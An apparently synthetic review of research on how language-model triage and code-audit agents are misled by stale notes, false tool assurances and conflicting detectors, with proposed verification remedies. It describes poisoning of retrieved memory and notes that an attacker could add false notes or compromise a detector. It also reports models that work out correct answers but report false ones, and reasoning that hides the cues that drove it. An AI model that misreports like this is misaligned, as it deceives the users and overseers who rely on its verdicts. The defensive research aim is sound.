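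Some of the conflicts arose before a model had to choose between sources. One case involved CVE-2020-1472, a flaw in Netlogon, the Windows service that handles logins across an organisation's network. Two sources described the same suspicious logins, but one attributed them to an attempt to exploit the flaw and the other to credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen elsewhere. The software that grouped reports merged the two into one incident with attributes from both. Later steps linked the behaviour to the wrong technique or malware family. A triage model that receives only the merged record cannot detect the disagreement.

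Another case concerned the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers. Some advisories stated that the patches fully resolved the threat, while others warned that attackers' backdoors could remain on a patched server. The conflicting reports led a system using a Qwen model to place too much trust in the patches. Both kinds of advisory contain some truth, because a patch can close the original hole without removing an attacker who is already inside. An agent that assumes a patched server is clean would make the same mistake as one that trusts a "mitigated" label on an infected machine.

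The researchers also tried a general consistency check. It changes supposedly incidental details, such as a report's date or the victim's industry, and flags the model's conclusion if it changes too. This is reasonable when the model is identifying who carried out an attack. With a vendor note, the verdict sometimes should change when the date does, so the check would penalize correct behaviour. A team using such a check would have to leave unchanged any dates that determine whether a record still applies.

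### Filtering out replaced facts

If retrieval has more influence than instructions, it may be better to remove outdated text before the model sees it. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before passing them on. It takes the four documents closest in meaning to the question and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document contains explicit language about replacement

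Recency ranges from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. For each question, the collection held one current document and two outdated ones.

With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. The smallest of the four reductions was not statistically significant, and poisoning rates remained at 53–61%. Without dates, the effect ranged from a 4.0-point reduction in poisoning to a 1.1-point increase. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any subject, which was worse than ordinary search. A triage team whose records lack reliable dates could not expect the gains seen with correct dates.

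An entry's age also doesn't establish whether it is valid. A two-year-old entry identifying the organisation's vulnerability scanner may still be right, while an entry added last week for a rented IP address may already be wrong.

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, describes a stricter approach that removes a fact once a newer one replaces it. He is writing about MemStrata, his own company's product. It works as follows:

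1. A language model splits each incoming statement into a subject, a relation and an object. "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds" becomes the setting, "is" and "1800 seconds".
2. The system looks for an active record with the same subject and relation.
3. If that record has a different object, the system marks it as no longer valid, links it to its replacement and stores the new statement. If the object is the same, the system treats the statement as a repeat.
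4. Searches return only active records. The old ones remain in a ledger with the dates on which they started and stopped being valid.

The rule compares subjects and relations because similarity scores cannot reliably distinguish a correction from a repetition. A correction that only changes "1800" to "3600" can score as high as a repetition that rewords much of the sentence. In a set of 98 labelled pairs, the average similarity to the original statement was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for duplicates.

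On four tests with changing facts about software, ordinary retrieval gave the old value 15–40% of the time when the model had to answer. MemStrata did so 0–3% of the time. Without its replacement rule, MemStrata's average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as ordinary retrieval's.

The comparison favours MemStrata, however, because only the order in which the statements arrived showed which was current. Ordinary retrieval did not use that order, so its model had no information about which statement was current. A fairer baseline would have attached a date to each statement. The tests were also small, with 20 to 30 scenarios each, and used a single 7-billion-parameter model and sentences written to a template. On statements in free prose, MemStrata extracted the facts properly in only about 44% of scenarios and scored 62%, compared with 74% for retrieval with a re-ranker.

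Yadav also found a flaw in an earlier version of his benchmark, which labelled outdated statements "[OUTDATED]". Removing the label reduced accuracy by 14 and 18 points for two comparison systems and by 4 points for MemStrata. The comparison systems had been relying on the label instead of working out which fact was current. A benchmark for detecting stale facts should therefore contain no words such as "old", "legacy" or "deprecated". In a deployed system, however, the asset database should supply such labels, provided that someone keeps them accurate.

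Other systems let a language model decide which memories to rewrite. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a run of one such system, LangMem, on 329 statements. LangMem made 375 updates and overwrote values that had been replaced, but it also stored things that no statement contained, such as a guess that the user was probably interested in cycling. In triage, a guess saved this way could later look like a recorded fact about a machine.

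Deleting a stale note also leaves behind any conclusions that depended on it. *PACMI* (2026) proposes invalidating those conclusions too, and tests this on 100 cases in which one memory supports a second and a later decision relies on the second. Similar chains occur in triage systems. If an analyst closed tickets because of the vendor note, an agent that searches past tickets may find the note's conclusion long after someone has deleted the note.

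None of these filters would catch the backup-vendor note. Nobody recorded a change when the vendor gave up the address, so the 14-month-old note is wrong but is still the database's newest record for that address. An attacker who can add notes could also exploit replacement rules by adding a newer false note to replace a true one.

### The vendor note with an expiry date

A note can expire even if nothing has replaced it. Suppose someone wrote the vendor note on 1 October 2025 and the alert arrives on 1 December 2026. The note could take either of these forms.

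| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Date only | "203.0.113.45 belongs to our approved backup vendor. Written 1 October 2025." |
| Explicit expiry | "On 1 October 2025, 203.0.113.45 belonged to our approved backup vendor. Valid until 31 December 2025. After that date, treat the owner as unknown until someone checks again." |

The first version requires the model to estimate how long vendors keep their addresses, while the second only requires it to compare two dates. The large models in the fixed-evidence test compared dates almost perfectly. This result has not been tested on security alerts, and there are several reasons it might not carry over.

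In the experiment, official sources had established when each recommendation ended, and one of the two options was the current answer. But nobody knows when the vendor gave up the address, so the note's expiry date is a guess made in advance. The note may become false before that date or remain true long after it. A team could set shorter periods for records that change quickly, such as who uses a home internet address, but it would still have to choose between checking notes more often and having more stale ones.

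Expiry also doesn't make a note false. In the earlier calculation, the 14-month-old note still halved the odds of an attack. A model that treated expiry as evidence against the vendor would overestimate the risk of legitimate backups whenever someone forgot to renew a note. The wording "treat the owner as unknown" is meant to prevent this, but it also discards the little evidence that the old note provides.

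The model must also compare the expiry date with the date of the activity, not the date of the investigation. The difference is small for an alert about last week's traffic. But the note was still valid in November 2025, so it applies to logs from that month even if the agent reads it a year later.

A team could test the idea by adapting the fixed-evidence experiment. They would change only the date of the activity in the logs, from before the note expires to after, and compare how often the model closes the alert. The logs should be less suspicious than those in the backup-vendor case, so that the note justifies closing the alert only while it is valid.

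## Code-audit experiments with false tool reports

Code audits are closer to alert triage than most of the question-answering experiments are. A model that audits code for security flaws can check a misleading note against the code in its input, much as a triage agent can check a note against the logs. In most of the question-answering experiments, the model could compare a false document only with its own memory.

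In these experiments, the code is the raw evidence and the enrichment is the output of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. An analyser can wrongly report that a safety check is missing or present.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models false warnings and false assurances. The models tended to check the warnings against the code and to accept the assurances.

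### How the audits worked

The code came from PrimeVul, a public collection of real security flaws in C and C++ programs. For each flaw, the collection includes the affected function before and after its developers fixed it. A good auditor should call the earlier version vulnerable and the later one safe.

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser, which lists the risky operations in a function and attaches notes to them. A "holds here" note gives a condition that the code guarantees at that point, and a "concern" gives something that the function does not guarantee. For example, one vulnerable function rejected ID numbers above 255 but not negative ones. The true notes included a concern about the negative numbers, and this concern disappeared once the fix added the missing check.

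The models audited the same functions with six different sets of notes.

| Notes supplied | Functions in the main set |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All true notes | 374 |
| True notes about the operations that the fix concerned | 189 |
| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurances, on vulnerable functions, that the missing check exists | 83 |
| False warnings, on fixed functions, that an existing check is missing or gives no protection | 97 |

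In the ID-number example, the false assurance was that line 12 checked for negative numbers, when it only returned an error code. A model could refute any of the false notes by reading the function. The main comparison was between false and true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note could not by itself explain a difference.

The main set had 187 pairs, and three further sets brought the total to 916. Eleven model configurations from four companies produced 16,572 audits.

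### The effect of false notes

Supplying all the true notes raised accuracy by 2 percentage points in both configurations tested, which was not statistically significant. In a preliminary experiment, deepseek-chat traced short Python programs, and none of its 337 checked statements about program structure was wrong. This suggests that the notes helped little because they mostly described things the model could already identify. Its mistakes in audits were omissions and poor judgements.

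False notes had a larger effect, which depended on their direction. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions: true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions: true notes → false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning (smaller sample) | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
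| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught only one that it had missed with them. With false warnings, it corrected eight of its verdicts on fixed functions and got no new ones wrong. In four of the seven models tested later, false assurances significantly reduced detection of real flaws, by 13 to 19 points. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

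The comparison may exaggerate the harm done by the false assurances themselves, because in the notes on a vulnerable function, the false assurance replaced a correct warning about the missing check. In a later test, deleting every assurance from the notes did not improve detection. Losing the correct warning may have caused most of the harm. Alternatively, the deletion may have removed useful true assurances along with the false ones, since it lowered the score by 10 points when all the notes were true. In triage, a vendor note usually accompanies the suspicious logs rather than replacing them.

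### Differences between models

Accuracy is a poor measure of deference when a model already favours one verdict. For example, qwen-plus called 77% of functions vulnerable even with true notes, so a false warning had little room to push it further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = share judged safe with false assurances − share judged safe with true notes

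warning shift = share judged vulnerable with false warnings − share judged vulnerable with true notes

asymmetry = assurance shift − warning shift

The asymmetry is 0 if models follow both kinds of false note equally, and positive if they follow false assurances more. It averaged +0.13 in the first four configurations. Because Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing those results, they wrote down a prediction and an analysis plan before testing seven new models. The asymmetry in the new models averaged +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. They kept the plan private until they had the data, so no one else can confirm when they wrote it.

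In the new models, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, and false warnings moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The asymmetry therefore comes from both trust in assurances and a tendency for false warnings to backfire.

Kimi-k2.6 was the only one of the seven models that neither kind of false note affected. It called 79% of functions vulnerable with true notes and cleared only 22% of the fixed ones, so its resistance to false assurances came with many false alarms. Qwen-plus also seemed unaffected by false assurances on the main set, but on a later set of 300 pairs they reduced its detection from 89% to 78%. A team that tests a model on one small sample could wrongly conclude that false assurances don't affect it.

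### Why assurances go unchecked

The models' answers suggest that a warning about a missing check leads them to inspect the operation, find the check and dismiss the warning, while an assurance that the check exists gives them a reason to stop looking. The models often repeated such assurances as facts and moved on to other operations. Liu and Gao compare this to automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on automated aids.

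A rule-based search for phrases disputing the note found them in 80% of deepseek-chat's answers to false warnings and 28% of its answers to false assurances. Nine of the eleven configurations disputed false warnings more often than false assurances. The exceptions were again kimi-k2.6, which disputed both at similar rates, and qwen-plus, which disputed 45% of false assurances and 36% of false warnings. When qwen-plus disputed an assurance, its verdict was right in 35 of 37 cases.

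Agents that use tools also catch obvious problems more often than hidden ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models treated a tool failure as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in 59% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems in 27% of trials that had none. A stale vendor note is a hidden problem because the lookup that returns it works normally.

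A model can also work out the correct answer and still report a false one. *CodeCrash* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly traced a function's result, then adopted a false comment about what the function returned. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results agents received from a calculation tool. When two Qwen models passed on a wrong number, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and the correct number 64–73% of the time. Of all the answers that repeated false search results or calculations, about 4% included a warning to the user.

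A model's written answer may also omit what influenced it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that all 15 models tested more often followed hints without mentioning them when the hints came from a tool than from a user. Liu and Gao therefore call their explanation consistent with the answers but not proven.

### Whether false assurances are harder to refute

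A possible objection is that models accept false assurances because these are harder to disprove. To refute a false assurance, a model has to establish that a check is absent, whereas it can refute a false warning just by finding a check that exists.

Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat only to check the claims in the notes. It marked each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear.

| Type of claim | Number | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
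|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assurance | 251 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| False warning | 428 | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True assurance | 203 | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| True warning | 488 | 45% | 31% | 24% |

When asked to check, the model refuted false assurances almost as often as false warnings, so it could usually find the error. This supports the view that the main problem in the audits was that the model failed to check.

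The objection is still partly valid. In 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim about 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones. The false assurances were also easier to check than many real ones would be, because each cited a specific line. The test included only one model.

The model also wrongly refuted 45% of true warnings, so some of its apparent care with warnings came from general scepticism. It refuted false assurances about 38 times as often as true ones, but false warnings only 1.8 times as often as true ones. A refutation is therefore strong evidence against an assurance but weak evidence against a warning. A triage system that discarded every warning its checker refuted could miss many real attacks.

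### Eight attempted remedies

Liu and Gao tried to make deepseek-chat defer less to the notes by presenting them in eight different ways. The table shows how each one changed the model's detection of vulnerable functions that came with false assurances, compared with the ordinary presentation.

| Remedy | Where tested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to treat notes as unverified and quote the code before relying on one | Main set | +11, not significant |
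| Delete all assurances | Main set | No effect |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | Main set | No effect |
| Relabel assurances as claims "to verify" | Main set, then new pairs | +18, then +8 (not significant) |
| Check claims in a separate call and hide the refuted ones | Development set | +6 |
| Check claims in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | Development set, then test set | +13, then +12 |
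| Have the model commit to a verdict before it receives the notes | Development set | +5 |
| Combine an early verdict with separately checked notes | Development set | +6 |

Relabelling assurances looked like the best of the first four remedies. It corrected 16 verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong (p = 0.001 after adjusting for multiple comparisons). On new pairs it corrected ten and made five wrong, which could easily be chance. Picking the best of several prompts on a small sample tends to exaggerate that prompt's benefit, so a security team should test its chosen prompt on alerts that weren't used to select it.

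Printing the cited lines failed even though it showed the model the contradiction. In the ID-number example, the model would have received the claim that line 12 checks for negative numbers next to line 12 itself, which contains no such check. Supplying the relevant log line next to an asset note may likewise help little unless something makes the agent compare them.

Giving a model a checklist may make its judgments less accurate. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and 11 with them. Presenting the same notes as a list of obligations to work through lowered the number to 5 or 6, because the model called more functions safe after finishing the list.

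Asking for a verdict before supplying the notes was the only remedy that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points when the model received all of them. The follow-up prompt told the model to keep its first verdict unless a note it had confirmed in the code gave a concrete reason to change it. An equivalent triage agent would assess the process record and network flows before looking up who owns the address. Comparing its verdicts before and after the lookup would also show how much the lookup had affected them. But this remedy did little against false assurances, and Liu and Gao did not include it in their final test.

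### Checking claims separately

The most successful remedy had two stages:

1. One call to the model receives the code and the tool's claims. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quotes the lines that decide the matter.
2. A second call performs the audit. It receives the confirmed claims as usual, the unclear ones marked as unconfirmed, and the refuted ones in a separate list with an instruction not to rely on them.

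On 300 pairs reserved for a final test, the method raised deepseek-chat's detection with false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not change its accuracy with true notes. For qwen-plus, detection with false assurances rose from 78% to 84% and detection with true notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was significant. The method doubles the number of calls, although the checking call is short.

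Showing the refuted claims worked better than hiding them, probably because a refuted assurance is informative. If the code contradicts the claim that a check exists, the check is missing. The separate call may therefore have restored the correct warning that the false assurance had replaced. This benefit may be smaller for a stale asset note, because refuting it shows that an address has changed hands but not that the new user is an attacker.

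Asking an agent to verify its tools' output within the same task has had weaker effects. Yang and colleagues found that such an instruction reduced the use of false search results from 75% to 70%, and of false calculations from 40% to 30%. Labelling search results as having low reliability also reduced the use of false ones to 70%. Telling the agent to compare results with prior knowledge reduced it to 68%, but also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94% to 91%.

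A second check also needs access to different evidence. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions about small data tables after a tool returned a false result. The model succeeded 89% of the time in one pass, 90% when a second pass checked the first answer, and 100% when a second pass started afresh without that answer. The higher score may not reflect a real advantage for starting afresh, because the automatic scoring was imperfect. When people rescored 20 of the tasks, they found that both two-pass methods had succeeded every time.

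Only the first tool result was false in that test, so later calls could return the correct data. In a more controlled experiment, Tao and Yin varied the evidence available to the second pass. With correct evidence, a fresh attempt succeeded in all 48 cases and a review of the earlier work succeeded in 47. With only corrupted evidence, both methods failed every time. An agent that repeats its asset lookup will likewise retrieve the same stale note, so a useful check has to use a different source, such as the process record or the current address registry.

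### Leaving the decision to a program

A model may also check the right line and still misunderstand it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in an Android audio driver. The code rejects numbers above 16 before using them, which appears to make the next step safe. But a large negative number passes the check and becomes 17 when the program copies it into a smaller variable. Both a language-model filter and human reviewers had missed the flaw. A separate verification call could make the same mistake, because the check is in the expected place.

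Dismissing a warning is harder to justify than confirming one, because it requires showing that no run of the program can cause the error. The researchers' system, EVIDENT, therefore does not let the model dismiss warnings itself. The model writes a small program that recreates the conditions around the suspicious code, and the system checks that this program has not left out relevant inputs. A static analyser then determines whether the error can occur. If any step fails, the warning stays open.

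The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 real warnings, 40 of them about confirmed flaws. With GPT-5.5, it dismissed 102 of the 160 false warnings and none of the 40 about confirmed flaws. Systems that let GPT-5.5 make the decision had slightly higher overall accuracy because they dismissed more false warnings, but they also dismissed 11 to 18 confirmed flaws. If missing a flaw is as bad as having to do 100 reviews, as in the backup-vendor example, missing 11 flaws is as bad as 1,100 reviews, while EVIDENT left only 58 false warnings to review.

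*VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses program analysis to check the premises of a model's verdict. The system rejected 89 of 97 false warnings and kept 85 of 90 real defects, so it reduced the risk of wrong dismissals but did not eliminate it. Alert triage has no equivalent way to rule out every possible attack, although an agent can check some claims against recorded network data.

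### Earlier verdicts and general labels

A general label gives a model less to check than a note about a specific line. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an earlier automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The functions also came from PrimeVul, in vulnerable and fixed versions.

Most models followed the label. Compared with the "SAFE" label, the "VULNERABLE" label raised the share of vulnerable functions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged by 28 points and the share of fixed functions it flagged by 32 points. The label made the model more willing to flag code but did not help it tell the two versions apart. The same pattern held for the study's other cues, such as the author's reputation. Across all models and cues, each one-point increase in the detection rate came with an increase of about one point in the false-alarm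 rate. GPT-5.2 did the opposite of what the label suggested, flagging 9 points fewer of the vulnerable functions when the label was "VULNERABLE".

These results seem to conflict with Liu and Gao's, since wrong "VULNERABLE" labels did produce false alarms. One likely reason is that a model can check whether line 12 tests for negative numbers, but a general verdict gives it no specific line to check. The comparisons also differed, since Shahriar and colleagues compared the two labels with each other, while Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes. In triage, a label such as "known malicious" could therefore cause unnecessary escalations even if the agent reliably rejects false warnings about specific events.

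The wording of a reassuring label also affected detection. In five of the models that followed the labels, "marked SAFE" changed detection by an average of 11 points from its level with a neutral prompt, while saying the code had "passed" its routine checks changed it by 4. Softening the "VULNERABLE" label made no difference. A tool that reports "no detections found" may therefore do less harm than one that reports the same result as "safe".

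A sentence in the prompt about avoiding delays from false alarms had a larger effect, reducing detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. A triage prompt that emphasizes alert fatigue might have a similar effect, although the study tested only code.

Labels can also produce correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 judged the code flawed only after the prompt attributed it to a senior security engineer, but it identified the actual flaw in just two of them. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found more generally that correct verdicts often rest on faulty reasoning, and that language model judges missed 87% of the reasoning flaws that its automated checks detected. A second model reviewing a triage report may therefore fail to show whether the report's explanation is sound.

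False reassurance does not always have an effect. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested code comments that falsely claimed an earlier security review or some other protection. Across eight models, detection changed by −5 to +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. The examples may have been too easy to reveal much deference, since the five commercial models detected 89–96% of the flaws without the comments and static-analysis tools could find all the flaws. Shahriar and colleagues found that labels affected detection more for flaws that require reasoning about how a program behaves than for flaws with a recognizable pattern. The backup-vendor alert also depends on such reasoning.

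Thornton also found that models given static-analysis findings as hints caught 47% of the flaws they had missed, whereas true notes barely helped in Liu and Gao's study. Thornton's test contained only vulnerable code, so it could not show whether the hints also increased false alarms.

### When models follow warnings

Models may be less sceptical of warnings when their task is to write code than when it is to judge it. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave three models a static analyser's warnings while the models wrote programs. One set of tasks required a server to accept connections from outside its own machine, a setting the analyser flagged as risky. Although the prompt told the models to put the task first, they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which broke the program.

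The warning correctly matched a pattern that is often dangerous but was necessary here, so it resembles a benign trigger more than an invented warning. The models also had to act on the warning, not just judge whether it was true. An agent that can isolate machines or block addresses might therefore act on a mistaken warning even if it would have rejected it when asked only for a verdict.

### From code to logs

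The largest difference between these audits and triage is that the code was static and each function was fully in the model's input, so reading line 12 could settle whether it contained a check. The models did not receive the rest of the program, and the analyser's notes did not cover it. Logs have gaps, so a missing entry is much less conclusive than a check missing from a function the model can read in full.

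Real problems are also rarer in alert triage. Half the functions in the PrimeVul pairs were vulnerable, but very few alerts belong to successful attacks. A model that flags most of what it reviews scores reasonably well in such an audit but would overwhelm a SOC with false alarms.

Applying separate verification to the backup-vendor alert shows that logs can confirm or refute much less than code can. The claims below come from the stale note and the agent's own false verdict.

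| Claim | What the process record and flows establish |
|---|---|
| The workstation contacts the address every 60 seconds | Confirmed by the flows |
| The address belongs to an approved backup vendor | Unclear, because the logs do not record ownership |
| The regular contact is scheduled backup traffic | Unclear, because the interval also fits malware |
| The encoded command is part of the backup client | Doubtful, because a word processor started the script, but not refuted |

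None of the doubtful claims is refuted outright, so the method would mostly label the reasons for closing the alert "not confirmed". Liu and Gao did not test the effect of that label separately, and unclear claims made up only 14–15% of the false ones in their check. An agent could still use each unclear claim to choose what to look up next. The check would also have to cover the agent's own inferences, such as the claim about the backup client.

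## Experiments with conflicting intrusion detectors

Triage agents often rely on the verdicts of detection tools. *Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) describes IDS-Agent, a language model that runs several classifiers on network traffic, looks up background knowledge and writes the final verdict. If the classifiers disagree, the model has to choose which one to rely on.

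*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested how well small models make this decision when some of the tools are wrong. The experiment used network traffic, so it is closer to alert triage than code audits are. But the models received only the detectors' labels (enrichment) and never the traffic records (raw evidence), so they could not check a label the way an auditing model can check line 12.

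### Four detectors and a shared wrong label

The traffic came from CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of harmless traffic and staged attacks that researchers recorded in a laboratory over five days. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), users found many errors in CIC-IDS2017, including wrong labels and badly constructed flows, and other researchers repaired the software and reprocessed the recordings. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that such errors substantially change reported detection performance. Zhang used a corrected release, which describes each flow with 82 numerical features.

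The flows belonged to six families: harmless traffic, port scans, password guessing, bots, and two kinds of denial-of-service attack, which overload a machine with requests. The attack comes from one source in DoS and from many in DDoS. Four detectors labelled each flow:

- A random forest and an XGBoost model, which both combine many decision trees, named the family with over 99.99% accuracy.
- An isolation forest, trained only on harmless traffic, reported "benign" or "anomalous" and was right 81% of the time.
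- A small decision tree, standing in for a rule-based detector, named the family with 99.3% accuracy.

Zhang then replaced the outputs of one, two or three detectors with the same wrong label. The label was "benign" for an attack (a false assurance) and a randomly chosen attack for a harmless flow (a false warning). In one version the same detectors stayed wrong for a whole block of flows, as they might after an attacker had compromised them, and in the other the wrong detectors changed from flow to flow. The false labels had the confidence scores normally given to correct ones, so the scores did not reveal the error.

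The main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each received a table with every detector's type, training data, label and confidence, then named a family or abstained. Five of the six equally common families were attacks, so most of the planted labels were false assurances. The results combine false assurances with false warnings, so they cannot show whether these models trust assurances more than warnings, as models did in the code audits.

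### Accuracy and follow rates

Zhang compared the models with methods that combine the labels by calculation:

- **Majority voting** chooses the label with the most votes. The isolation forest's "anomalous" counts as a fraction of a vote for each attack family.
- **Reliability weighting** gives more weight to detectors that made fewer mistakes on earlier, labelled data. It is the odds calculation from the vendor-note example with measured error rates in place of guesses.
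- **Dawid–Skene estimation** infers each source's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the right answers. It alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating how often each source gets them wrong.

Researchers also use Dawid–Skene estimation to combine labels from several language models, as in *Beyond Keywords* (2026). The method assumes that sources make errors independently. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) says language models violate this assumption because they share training data. A shared wrong label also violates the assumption.

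The table gives accuracy, with the follow rate in parentheses. Ranges cover the two versions of the experiment, and abstentions count as errors.

| Method | No wrong detectors | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 100% | 71–72% (28–29%) | 28–31% (69–72%) | 0% (100%) |
| Reliability weighting | 100% | 98% (2%) | 53–55% (45–47%) | 7% (93%) |
| Dawid–Skene | 100% | 87–100% (0–13%) | 45–84% (16–55%) | 0% (100%) |
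| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 64–72% (2%) | 29–34% (17–19%) | 7–8% (49–52%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 50–54% (0%) | 16–21% (7–10%) | 0% (39–40%) |

Majority voting failed surprisingly often with one wrong detector, probably because the isolation forest also labels many attacks benign, which produces a tie. Dawid–Skene estimation worked perfectly when a single detector was always wrong, but did worse when the wrong detector kept changing. When two detectors were persistently wrong in the same way, it could not determine which pair was reliable.

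When one detector was wrong, both models were far less accurate than reliability weighting. When three were wrong, the models repeated the false label for about half of the flows, compared with nearly all for the calculated methods. Despite their low accuracy, the models therefore have an advantage in the worst case, since abstaining is less harmful than wrongly closing an alert.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised Llama's accuracy to 86–88% when one detector was wrong. But when three detectors were wrong, the two models followed them more often, with rates rising from 39–52% to 50–61%.

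### Abstaining instead of following

Zhang made one detector wrong and varied only its confidence score. No model adopted the false label more than 9% of the time, and higher confidence did not raise that rate, which suggests that over-trust is not the whole problem. Models abstained more often instead. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of flows when the wrong detector reported 50% confidence, on 13% when it reported 99%, and on 25–34% with the near-certain scores from the main experiment. The larger Qwen2.5-14B abstained more than the 7B model at every confidence level.

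The models' explanations suggest that they relied on how many detectors agreed. When they abstained on flows with false labels, they cited conflict between the detectors in 94% of explanations, even when three of the four agreed. When they followed a false label, they cited the number of detectors that agreed in 95% of explanations. Counting detectors protects against a single wrong one but leads to extra reviews, and it offers no protection once most of them are wrong.

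An attacker who controlled a single detector could therefore do little to make these models close an alert, but could cause many unnecessary reviews by analysts. Ordinary disagreement between detectors had a similar effect. On 300 flows where the unaltered detectors disagreed, Llama abstained on 63%, while reliability weighting and Dawid–Skene estimation were at least 99% accurate. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy from 37% to 23%.

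Zhang estimates that a model used this way would needlessly escalate about 2,400 flows of this traffic a day. That figure matches the total number of disagreements, so at Llama's abstention rate it would be closer to 1,500. Either would seriously burden a SOC.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task with conflicting evidence in which models relied on tool verdicts when they should have declined to report any finding.

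### Research on single faulty tools

Most research on faulty tools gives the model one wrong result and no second tool to contradict it. An early example, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024), tested five models on arithmetic problems with a broken calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong output and invent a justification for it. A short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. GPT-4 started at 86% and gained only 3 points.

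Newer models still follow plausible tool errors. In Yang and colleagues' study of unreliable tools, the one that included the corrupted calculations, 14 models adopted plausible false search results 68% of the time on average, and 56% of the time on questions they could answer without searching. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted them about half the time overall, and 33–40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly unaided.

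Whether a model calls a tool itself or receives the output from the user can also affect how often it accepts that output. Six of the models adopted wrong calculations 40% of the time when they had called the tool themselves, but 2% of the time when the user supplied the same output. For search results, the two rates were about equal. The comparison is imperfect because the two conditions also differed in whether the model had access to a tool. Zhang put the detectors' labels in the prompt as a table, so an agent that runs the detectors itself might follow them more often.

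Warnings do not help consistently in longer tasks. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required several tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked and about 6% when some silently returned wrong data. A prompt that mentioned possible failures raised the 6% to 25–28%. But in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, telling two Claude Haiku 4.5 configurations to check each result did not make them better at noticing silent errors (61% before, 60% after).

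Models can also trust tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. At least 15% of their wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result from the code in favour of their own reasoning. Unlike a triage model, they had their own alternative answer.

Giving a model the raw evidence may not be enough to prevent over-trust. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave small open-weight models 16 readings of a risk level, or a written summary of them, and asked whether the next value would be high or low. The prompt also included a forecasting tool's wrong answer and stated that the tool had analysed the same observations, so the forecast added no new data. The models were almost always right without the forecast, but some Qwen3 and Gemma models fell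 to nearly 0% accuracy when it came after the observations. Putting the observations last helped considerably, and the Llama and Mistral models were less affected by the forecast in either order.

The effect was smaller in *ToolGate* (2026), where agents could compare a tool's output with an image. A wrong output overturned a correct judgment in 43 of 309 cases. The effect on a triage agent that receives both the process record and a tool's verdict could fall anywhere between these results.

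### Checking labels against the traffic

Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV), gives the system access to evidence that the detectors cannot alter. It compares each flow with labelled flows from the training data, using a trust score that Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, devised to judge whether to believe a classifier's prediction:

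trust score of a family = distance to the nearest known flow of any other family / distance to the nearest known flow of this family

A score above 1 means that the flow looks more like this family than like any other. The method works as follows:

1. Each detector gets one equal vote, and the system ignores its reported confidence. "Anomalous" is consistent with every attack family.
2. The system measures conflict as 1 minus the share of detectors that support the leading family.
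3. It calculates the trust scores from the flow's features.
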